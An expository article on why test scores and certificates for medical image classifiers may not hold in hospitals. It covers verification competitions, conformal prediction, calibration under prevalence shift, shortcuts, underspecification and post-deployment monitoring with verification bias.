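VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, as in every year since 2021. They still call verifying neural networks "an open problem".

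The networks in the competition are mostly small. In the previous edition, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and took colour pictures of at most 56 by 56 pixels (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The extended track included one network with 138 million parameters, for which the easiest tasks changed a single pixel. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports results with α,β-CROWN on image classifiers of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, a range that includes ResNet-50's size. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory per graphics card by 34% to 39% on wide networks by dividing the weights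 between two cards, without changing the resulting bounds.

Because of rounding, a proof about a classifier may not hold for the program that a hospital runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. A picture very close to the boundary between two labels can get different labels from different software. Some tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding in their proofs.

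### Blur and brightness

Many changes in a clinic are much larger than those in the proofs. A patient who moves during a scan can blur the whole image. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure how networks cope with such changes. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network gives the correct label $y$ after a random change $\delta$ from a specified distribution:

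$$R(x,\gamma)=P\bigl(f(x+\delta)=y\bigr),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma .$$

PathMNIST contains images of bowel tissue in nine classes, including 7,180 test images. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the original test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus, 40.2% under motion blur, and 62.8% under brightness changes in one direction and 76.8% in the other. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the original images and had higher probabilistic robustness under defocus, at 72.3%, but was only slightly more robust under motion blur, at 40.7%.

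These figures are estimates, and they depend on the type and strength of blur that Zhang and colleagues chose. A hospital whose scanner produces milder blur might see far fewer errors. An average can also hide a group of images on which the network nearly always fails. Still, a hospital would probably learn more from the 40% figure than from a certified radius too small to cover a change of one brightness level.

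Randomized smoothing starts from a similar quantity. When the top label is correct, $p_A$ is the probability of a correct answer under random noise, and the theorem uses it to guarantee that no small enough change to the image alters the answer. Zhang and colleagues have no such theorem for blur, so a high score would not rule out that some particular blur changes the answer.

### Conformal prediction

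Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of just one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a trained classifier, a limit $\alpha$ on how often the set may miss the correct label, and a calibration set of $n$ labelled pictures not used in training.

1. For each calibration picture, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the softmax output for the correct label. A high score means that the classifier gave the correct label a low probability.
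2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold $\hat q$.
3. For a new picture, return every label with a softmax output of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 500 calibration pictures and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with an output of at least 0.30. An X-ray with outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 gets "pneumonia" alone. One with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, and a physician has to decide.

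The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P\bigl(Y\in\mathcal C(X)\bigr)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $\mathcal C(X)$ is the set for a new picture $X$ and $Y$ is its correct label. The upper limit also requires a rule for breaking ties. The probability of including the correct label is called coverage.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new case and the calibration cases would not change their joint probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label when that position is among the lowest 451, which happens with probability 451/501, or 90.02%.

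The 90% coverage guarantee holds even for a network with random outputs, but its sets would be useless. A good classifier can also give unhelpful results. If a two-label classifier is right on more than 90% of the calibration pictures, the threshold falls below 0.5, and a new picture with outputs near 0.5 may get an empty set. Some versions of the method add a rule to prevent this.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration pictures, the actual coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

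### Coverage for a particular patient

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 5% of patients are ill and the set contains the correct label for only half of them. Overall coverage can still be 90% if it is about 92% for everyone else:

$$0.05\times0.50+0.95\times0.921\approx0.90 .$$

Even 0% coverage among the ill would be compatible with the guarantee, as long as the others had about 95%.

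A patient would prefer 90% coverage for people with an X-ray exactly like theirs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Detailed images almost never repeat exactly, so a finite sample can't rule out a different relationship between image and disease for this particular X-ray. When the prediction is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that the prediction range would need infinite expected length at almost every such input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the result as forcing a trivial prediction set. For a classifier, the same reasoning means every label would have to appear in the set at least 90% of the time, whatever the image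 shows.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of patients. One way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell in a single group of the minimum size, 90% of that group would still be covered. They prove for numerical predictions that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. A classifier with 93.5% accuracy would have to return both labels for many patients to reach 99.5% coverage.

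If the groups are named in advance, the guarantee can hold within each one. For example, a hospital can calculate separate thresholds for adults and children. It can also calculate a threshold for each correct label. The set then includes "pneumonia" when that label's score passes the threshold calculated from pneumonia patients, so at least 90% of pneumonia patients get a set that includes their disease. Many healthy patients may also get a set that includes "pneumonia", since a set with both labels counts as correct.

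Separate thresholds need enough cases in each group. If 5% of 500 calibration patients are ill, the pneumonia threshold depends on 25 people. The actual coverage among ill patients then has about a 5% chance of being below 82%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for the spread of coverage. With fewer than nine ill patients, the required position in the ranking doesn't exist, and every set has to include "pneumonia".

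Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the average of other kinds of error, provided the error can only shrink as the prediction sets grow. Angelopoulos and Bates use it to mark gut polyps in images while missing at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the method chooses a cut-off at which the average error on those images is at most 9.91%, slightly below the 10% target. The limit applies to the average over images, so the method could still miss some small polyps completely.

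Conformal prediction can also adjust for some known differences between the calibration data and later data. In one example, half the calibration scans come from infants, but only 5% of later patients are infants. Giving the adult scans more weight restores the guarantee, as long as the relationship between scan and disease has stayed the same and someone knows how the mix of patients has changed.

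### Certifying the error rate of accepted answers

A hospital using selective prediction needs to limit errors among the answers it accepts without review. In *Adapt or Calibrate*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested how much current methods can certify. They gave five general-purpose vision-language models medical image questions from three benchmarks and compared nine measures of confidence. The models answered 31% to 72% of questions correctly, depending on the model and benchmark.

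Learn-then-Test calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers for each of 100 confidence thresholds, then keeps the most permissive threshold whose limit is within a chosen tolerance. With at least 95% probability over the choice of labelled questions, the error rate among accepted answers to future exchangeable questions stays within that tolerance.

Trying 100 thresholds requires stronger evidence for each one. With a single threshold fixed in advance, certifying an error rate below 5% takes about 60 accepted answers without an error. Dividing the 5% chance of a false certificate among 100 thresholds raises that number to about 150 for each threshold.

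The table gives the share of test answers that a single threshold for all five models could accept at a 20% error tolerance. In the middle column, all the labelled questions were used to set a threshold on an existing measure of a model's uncertainty about each word. In the last column, half of them were used to retrain a program that predicts whether an answer is right.

| Benchmark | Labelled questions | Threshold only | Retraining and threshold |
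|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 1,000 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many clinical tasks) | 2,500 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

At a 10% tolerance, none of the 77 combinations in the main comparison produced a certificate for the five models together, and at 5%, none of 462 combinations produced any certificate. Individual models did better. On SLAKE, the best one could have 70.0% of its answers accepted at a 20% tolerance and 26.9% at 10%. These individual figures are more relevant to a hospital, which would normally use one model. More accurate models might have more of their answers accepted.

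Certified thresholds almost always stayed within the 20% tolerance on test questions, exceeding it in 1 of 210 cases, at 20.3%. Thresholds that met the tolerance on the labelled questions but were not certified exceeded it on test questions in 409 of 778 cases. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, chosen without any local labels, exceeded it in 12 of 28.

Dependence between cases matters here too. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the five models' answers to each SLAKE question as independent, one measure appeared to certify 26.9% of answers. Counting each question once reduced this to 6.0%. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image, and the same images appear in the calibration and test halves. Counting each image once is appropriate for questions about new images. With that count, none of the nine existing measures had a certificate on SLAKE, although a retrained measure still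 certified 30.6% of answers.

The researchers call a certificate "a statistical statement, not a clinical one". Another AI model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, no clinician reviewed the labels, and all errors count equally. A 20% tolerance would also be far too high for many medical decisions.

### Certifying calibration

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer, which none of the robustness certificates above rules out. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to certify calibration under small changes to medical images. Their method takes a trained network and a labelled calibration set, and groups the answers by confidence. For each group $k$ it limits the gap between accuracy $A_k$ and mean confidence $P_k$ after any change $\delta$ of size at most $R$:

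$$|A_k(\delta)-P_k(\delta)|\ \le\ \widehat{\text{Cal}}_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m_k}}+L_kR .$$

The first term is the gap measured on unaltered images. The second allows for sampling error with $m_k$ images, and the third limits how far confidence can move, where $L_k$ is the steepest rate at which confidence changes. The bound covers only answers whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the group to stay inside it when the image is altered. If the measured gap is 0.05, the group has 200 images, $L_k$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.25. For answers with 90% confidence, the certificate would then allow any accuracy above about 65%.

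Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image tasks, with four networks and five kinds of change. On the eight tasks where test and calibration images were similar, the bound held in 90% to 99% of groups, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. But the bounds were loose. For the two smaller vision transformers, they differed from the actual calibration gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average.

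The guarantee can fail in up to 10% of groups, so it is not a strict proof. This is partly because the researchers estimate $L_k$ from the slope at each original image, and confidence may change faster a short distance away. They also used one sampling term for all groups because some groups had so few images. This term describes chance differences between samples, but an attacker chooses each change deliberately. If the change flips an answer, accuracy can fall by more than the term allows.

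The researchers present the method as a first step and stress that it doesn't guarantee accuracy. On three sets of organ images that differed from the calibration data, the bound for ResNet-18 held in only 23% to 57% of groups.

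## Why a test score may not hold in deployment

A test score records how a classifier performed on one collection of pictures. Sampling margins and most statistical guarantees assume that later pictures come from the same source. In a hospital, the patients, the share of them who are ill, and the cameras may differ from those in the test collection.

### Prevalence

A classifier's NetTrustScore can rise or fall sharply while the classifier stays the same, because Wong and colleagues weight each label's average by how often the label occurs. Take a pneumonia classifier that averages 0.60 on ill patients and 0.95 on healthy ones. At prevalence $\pi$ its score is

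$$T=0.60\,\pi+0.95\,(1-\pi).$$

The classifier scores 0.775 on a balanced test set, where half the patients are ill, and about 0.947 at a hospital where 1% are ill. The improvement comes entirely from the larger share of healthy patients, who are easier to classify. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" with full confidence would score even higher at that hospital, at 0.99.

By contrast, the share of alarms that are correct falls, as it did for the hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it drops from 90% on the balanced set to about 8% at 1% prevalence.

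*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a competition called RARE25. Eleven teams built networks to find neoplasia (early cancerous changes) in endoscope images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that leads to cancer in fewer than 1% of patients a year. About one test image in eight showed neoplasia. At the threshold where the winning network found 90% of these, 32% of its alarms were correct. The organisers then reduced the neoplasia images to 1 for every 100 others, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups. Only 3.5% of alarms were then correct, which is about 28 false alarms for each correct one, up from two. In both calculations, the network flagged roughly a quarter of the images without neoplasia.

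A change in prevalence also makes calibrated confidences wrong. If a classifier is calibrated at prevalence $\pi$ and the new prevalence is $\pi'$, Bayes' rule turns a stated probability $p$ into

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

A pneumonia probability of 0.92, calibrated on a balanced set, corresponds to odds of 11.5 to 1. At 1% prevalence, those odds have to be divided by 99, so only about 10% of patients with this score would have pneumonia, although the screen would still show "pneumonia, 0.92".

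Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it multiplies every log-odds value by the same factor, while the correction subtracts a constant, here the logarithm of 99. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues confirmed the problem on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They tested networks on balanced data and then on data from simulated hospitals where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent it.

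Their remedy adds a constant for each class and reweights the calibration examples by each class's expected frequency divided by its old frequency. It kept calibration error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. A hospital can use it with only an estimate of its own prevalence and no newly labelled images. Few researchers seem to take this step. Among 53 publications that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

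Recalibrating a model on the wrong population does little to improve its scores. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of children's chest X-rays, a temperature fitted on validation data reduced calibration error on the official test set only from 0.172 to 0.169, and increased it in 9 of 26 runs. Decision thresholds chosen on validation data also transferred poorly. Choosing the threshold using the test labels, which is impossible in practice, raised balanced accuracy by a further 0.083.

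Guarantees that cover each class separately hold up better than average guarantees when the mix of classes changes. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) examines certificates that limit disagreement in language models' accept-or-reject decisions to 5%. When the share of rejections varied between 5% and 50%, disagreement for the worst of eleven models reached between 5.7% and 9.5% under a certificate for the average decision. With separate certificates for the two decisions, the highest disagreement was 3.9%. Separate guarantees work only if the cases within each class stay the same, and a new camera, for example, could change them.

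### Cameras, lighting and rejected images

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, does not grade photographs below a set quality. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They describe a conflict between the system's quality threshold and the images that clinics with few resources can produce. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected.

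*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening disease. Accuracy and rejection rate have to be read together. If a system is right on 95% of the images it grades but rejects 30%, it gives a correct answer for only about two patients in three.

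Rejection was still common years later. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 patients after the Google system had screened about 600,000. The software rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, while ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The difference was partly deliberate, because the developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy.

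Image quality also depends on who takes the picture. A Temple University study reported by MDedge found that 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialist clinics. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras and don't dilate the pupils.

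A developer who removes poor images before testing gets a trust score for good images only. If the clinic also rejects poor images, the score at least stays relevant to the results patients receive. Without that filter, the network would classify poor images too, and ResNet-18 misclassified more than half of the motion-blurred tissue images in the previous section.

### Shortcuts

A network can learn any feature that predicts the label in its training data, including features unrelated to the disease it is meant to detect. Many early COVID-19 datasets combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could score well by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks relied on such cues, including the letters that mark the left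 or right side of the body. They also found that performance dropped on X-rays from new hospitals. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) likewise describes an apparently accurate COVID-19 model that responded most to parts of the image outside the lungs.

A test set drawn from the same sources as the training data can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Testing the model on images whose correct answer is certain from other evidence, such as their date, sometimes reveals it. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) applies two COVID-19 models to four sets of chest X-rays, three of which predate the spread of the disease. Any positive result on those three is a false alarm, which can be identified without a radiologist.

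More detailed labels may discourage shortcuts. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compares a network trained on finer labels with an ordinary one. The two performed similarly for most diseases on images from the original source, but the network trained on finer labels did better on outside images. Adding data was less reliable. When the researchers added X-rays from a large public collection to the ordinary network's training set, its performance on the original source fell considerably for four of nine diseases.

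Developers still have to watch for shortcuts. Some of the RARE25 training images contained compression marks left by the software that removed patients' identities, and the test images had none, which Jaspers and colleagues warn could create a subtle mismatch. One team covered the corners of its training images with artificial masks to keep its networks from learning from what appeared there.

### Patients hidden in an average

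In the Indian sample, the software rejected 20.9% of photographs overall, but 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among the rest. A clinic that sees mainly older people should expect the software to reject about a third of its patients' photographs, even with the same camera. Brant and colleagues suggest clouding in the eye and pupils that do not dilate fully as possible reasons, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to check this.

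Sensitivity, like a trust score, can hide differences between groups. If a classifier finds 60% of pneumonias in patients over 80 and 92% in younger ones, its sensitivity is about 90% on a test set where 5% of the pneumonia patients are over 80. On a geriatric ward where 80% of the pneumonia patients are over 80, its sensitivity is about 66%. Demographic trust spectra, the group averages from the credit card study, would reveal a gap like this if someone had recorded the patients' ages and compared the age groups.

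Some patient groups differ in how advanced their disease is, which a demographic breakdown would not show. In RARE25, all the teams consistently detected advanced neoplasia with clear visual signs, but most missed very subtle early cases. Sensitivity would therefore be higher on a test set with many advanced cases than in a surveillance programme. The early cases are also the most important to find during surveillance, because doctors can often treat them through the endoscope.

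### Networks that tie on the test set

Two classifiers can have identical scores on a test set and behave in opposite ways at a new hospital. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an X-ray shows a cloudy area in the lung and −1 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be 1 if a portable machine took the picture and −1 otherwise. Each classifier calculates

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad w_1+w_2=1,$$

and answers "pneumonia" when $s$ is positive. Suppose that in the test set, every patient with pneumonia was too ill to leave bed and had a portable X-ray, and nobody else did. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so $s=x_1$ whatever the weights are. All such classifiers give the same answers with the same confidence, and every trust score, calibration error and AUC calculated from those outputs is the same too.

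At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, $x_2$ is always 1. A classifier with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gets $s=-0.8$ for a healthy patient and correctly answers "no pneumonia". One with weights 0.1 and 0.9 gets $s=+0.8$, so it flags every healthy patient as having pneumonia.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for cases where several different solutions do equally well on the training data and the test. They trained copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test data but differently in stress tests, such as one using retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set.

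Random starting values still matter in practice. One RARE25 team reported that its results were sensitive to them and to how it had split the data, so it averaged ten separately trained networks. A trust score is therefore evidence about one trained network. If a company retrains the network, even with the same method and data, the new version needs its own test, which must include conditions where networks trained this way could behave differently.

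### High confidence on unfamiliar pictures

With two labels, softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so a change of equipment can raise the confidence. If a scanner with higher contrast widened the gap by 50% for the X-ray with a confidence of 0.92, the confidence would rise to 0.975, whether or not the patient had pneumonia.

Confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. If a hospital's classifier gives every answer with a confidence of 0.935 and is right 93.5% of the time, its NetTrustScore is 0.878. If a new scanner reduces its accuracy to 75% and its confidence doesn't change, the score falls to 0.718. But the hospital needs labelled images from the new scanner to calculate the second score, and it can't detect the drop from the classifier's confidence alone.

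*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on increasingly distorted images. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit on distorted ones, while ensembles of several networks generally performed best.

The same problem affects newer medical models. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tests seven calibration methods on eight models that process both images and text. For each model, it ranks the methods by calibration error on familiar data and again on outside data, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On retinal images, agreement was near zero or negative for most models, so a developer who picked the best method on familiar images would have little reason to expect it to be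 the best at another clinic.

Shift can also make a system withhold more answers than intended, rather than give false certainty. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes an ensemble that gives advice only when its member networks agree closely enough, with a threshold intended to let half the images through. On 614 ultrasound images from an outside dataset, only 20.5% passed. After a second filter removed answers with middling probabilities, the system gave advice on 100 images and left 514 to a radiologist.

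The probabilities had become unreliable here, with a calibration error of 0.19, but the ensemble's disagreement still gave some protection. Using it meant that the system saved much less work than planned, because it advised against a needle biopsy for only six images. None of the six was malignant, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, six correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

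### Right once or right every time

General-purpose AI models now answer many easy questions about pictures correctly, but less consistently than their single-try scores would imply. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

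Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. The exam does show that a model can often answer a question and still fail on a close variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those errors than with text.

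An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same file, so testing it on slightly different images of the same subject would reveal more than repeating the test on one file. If a radiographer takes two X-rays of a patient a minute apart, the files will differ slightly, but a hospital would want the same answer for both. Accuracy and NetTrustScore can't detect when the answers differ if the test set has only one image per patient.

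### Tests at other hospitals and in daily use

External validation, which means testing at a hospital that supplied no training data, usually gives a lower score. One RARE25 team measured an average AUC of 0.946 by cross-validation, in which a network is repeatedly trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth. On separate images, the AUC was 0.771. All the images came from the same model of endoscope, but the training images came from two Dutch centres and the later ones from a group of twelve centres. The team finished second in the final ranking, so an unusually poor network is unlikely to explain the drop.

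Larger models haven't removed the problem. In *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review models pretrained on very large and varied datasets, and conclude that these models often classify diseases significantly worse on outside datasets. They also find too few studies that follow patients forward in time to see whether the models improve outcomes.

Tests at outside hospitals can predict a model's performance in deployment better than internal tests do. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (2021) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.80 on later images from the developers' own hospitals, and 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside universities. When twelve US hospitals used the model on new patients, its AUC was 0.70 and stayed there for 19 weeks.

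Google's retinal screening system is a more encouraging case. After several years of use at 45 Indian sites with three makes of camera, it had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe retinopathy. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also lead to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease received one. About half the alarms for severe disease were false, as the formula predicts at a prevalence of 3.7%. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, included only images on which all three ophthalmologists agreed. Leaving out disputed images probably made the results look somewhat better, since those are likely to be the hardest.

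According to Retinal Physician, EyeArt, another retinal system, was tested prospectively on 30,000 consecutive patients at three UK screening centres. Its sensitivity for high-risk disease was safe. It agreed with human graders on only 68% of the patients without retinopathy, but even that level of agreement could halve the graders' workload.

Sweden's MASAI trial put AI in breast screening through a harder test by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI, which set how many radiologists read each image and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected, with a similar rate of false positives and 44% less reading. The trial measured how radiologists and the software performed together on the women who came for screening, so its results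 don't depend on a test set resembling those women. They still apply most directly to Swedish screening with that software.

### What has to stay the same

A test score can transfer to a new hospital only under some assumption about what has stayed the same. The strongest assumption is that nothing relevant has changed. Conformal prediction, for example, requires exchangeability. Under weaker assumptions, only some of the results still hold.

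| What changes | What must stay the same | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients | How images of ill patients look, and how images of healthy ones look | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the average trust for each label; NetTrustScore after reweighting |
| Mix of known patient groups | Images and disease rates within each group | Results for each group; overall results after reweighting, if the test covered every group |
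| Equipment, or a cue the network relies on | No general rule | Nothing without further evidence |

Godau and colleagues rely on the assumption in the first row. They argue that because the disease produces the signs in the image, pneumonia should look the same whether it is common or rare. That is reasonable when prevalence rises in winter, but much less so when a family doctor and a specialist hospital use the same classifier, because the hospital's patients are often sicker and their disease more visible.

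Unlabelled images can't confirm the assumption. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that prevalence can be estimated accurately from data, and the simplest method uses the share of images that a classifier flags:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} .$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the classifier flags 18% of images, the estimated prevalence is 10%. But if a new scanner had lowered the specificity to 85%, a prevalence of 4% would also lead to 18% of images being flagged. The hospital would then correct the classifier's confidences for a prevalence of 10% when the true figure was 4%. Labeling a sample of the new images would distinguish the two cases, and Godau and colleagues call such local validation indispensable even after their correction.

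Without any assumption about the unfamiliar cases, we can only put bounds on a classifier's score in deployment. Suppose a classifier has a NetTrustScore of 0.90, and 10% of a hospital's X-rays come from a scanner that the test didn't cover, while the rest match the test set. The marks for the unfamiliar X-rays could average anything from 0 to 1, so the score at that hospital lies between 0.81 and 0.91. If half the X-rays came from the new scanner, the range would be 0.45 to 0.95.

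## Monitoring a deployed classifier and the people who use it

Wong and colleagues intended their scores for continuous monitoring, but each recalculation requires the correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that these answers are often delayed, expensive or unavailable after deployment. It cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

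### Missed cancers that never enter the score

Suppose a classifier reads scans from 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer. It flags 500 patients, including 150 who have cancer, and misses the other 50. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The hospital biopsies only the flagged patients, so it learns the correct answer for only those 500 scans.

| | All 10,000 patients | The 500 with a biopsy |
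|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Average trust for "cancer" | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average trust for "no cancer" | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.87 | 0.34 |

Measured sensitivity is perfect because a cancer that nobody biopsies can't count as missed. Healthy patients enter the data only as false alarms, which pulls the measured NetTrustScore down to 0.34. If the hospital raises the threshold so that the classifier flags only 100 patients, 90 of them with cancer, the measured score rises to 0.82, even though the number of missed cancers increases from 50 to 110.

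Some of these cancers will surface later, when symptoms appear. If that takes up to two years, the hospital can't complete its score for this January until two years from now, and by then it may have replaced the scanner or the software.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study protocol for AI on prostate MRI, describes the same problem. Patients with low suspicion scores from radiologists are less likely to have a biopsy, so the data undercount their cancers. Statisticians call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it to 1983. According to *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025), leaving out unlabelled cases generally biases a performance estimate unless labels are missing completely at random.

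The prostate researchers plan to assess the bias by weighting. If one in ten low-scoring patients has a biopsy, each patient with a biopsy counts ten times. This works only if patients with biopsies have the same risk of disease as similar patients without them, and doctors often order tests for reasons that the image doesn't show. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes the consequence for heart tracings. Tested patients with a normal-looking tracing can have a high risk of disease that untested patients with the same tracing don't have, because doctors had other reasons to suspect disease in the patients they tested.

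Selective labels and distribution shift can also occur together. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes an estimator for that case. In healthcare tests, the estimator tracked performance more reliably than methods that handle only one problem.

### Checking a sample of unflagged patients

A more direct remedy is to look for the missed cases. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work with algorithms that search health records, but their method suits the biopsy example too. Reviewers check every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. If they confirm $a$ cases among the flagged patients and find $c$ more in a sample of $m$ out of $N_-$ unflagged ones, the estimates are

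$$\widehat{\text{missed}}=\frac{N_-}{m}\,c,\qquad \widehat{\text{sensitivity}}=\frac{a}{a+\widehat{\text{missed}}} .$$

If reviewers check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged patients and find three cancers, they would estimate that the classifier missed 57 cancers and has a sensitivity of 72% (95% confidence interval 47% to 89%). Checking 2,000 patients and finding 11 cancers would narrow the interval to between 63% and 83%. If reviewers found no cancers among 500 patients, the classifier could still have missed about 55, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

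Reviewers can use a first sample to decide which groups to check next. In simulations by Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, concentrating the review on riskier groups narrowed the intervals when missed cases clustered in those groups, but helped little when the risk score was uninformative.

A hospital can't biopsy people at random, so it would have to rely on a second radiologist or later follow-up. Random checks matter most when no radiologist reads the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests random checks for software that reports normal X-rays by itself, because the usual audits of discrepancies between readers are no longer possible.

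Some researchers save labour by reviewing only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes one such study, of 9,954 head CT scans. It treated the AI's answer as correct whenever it matched the radiology report, and specialists reviewed only the 447 disagreements. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a haemorrhage, the study counted the scan as a correct negative.

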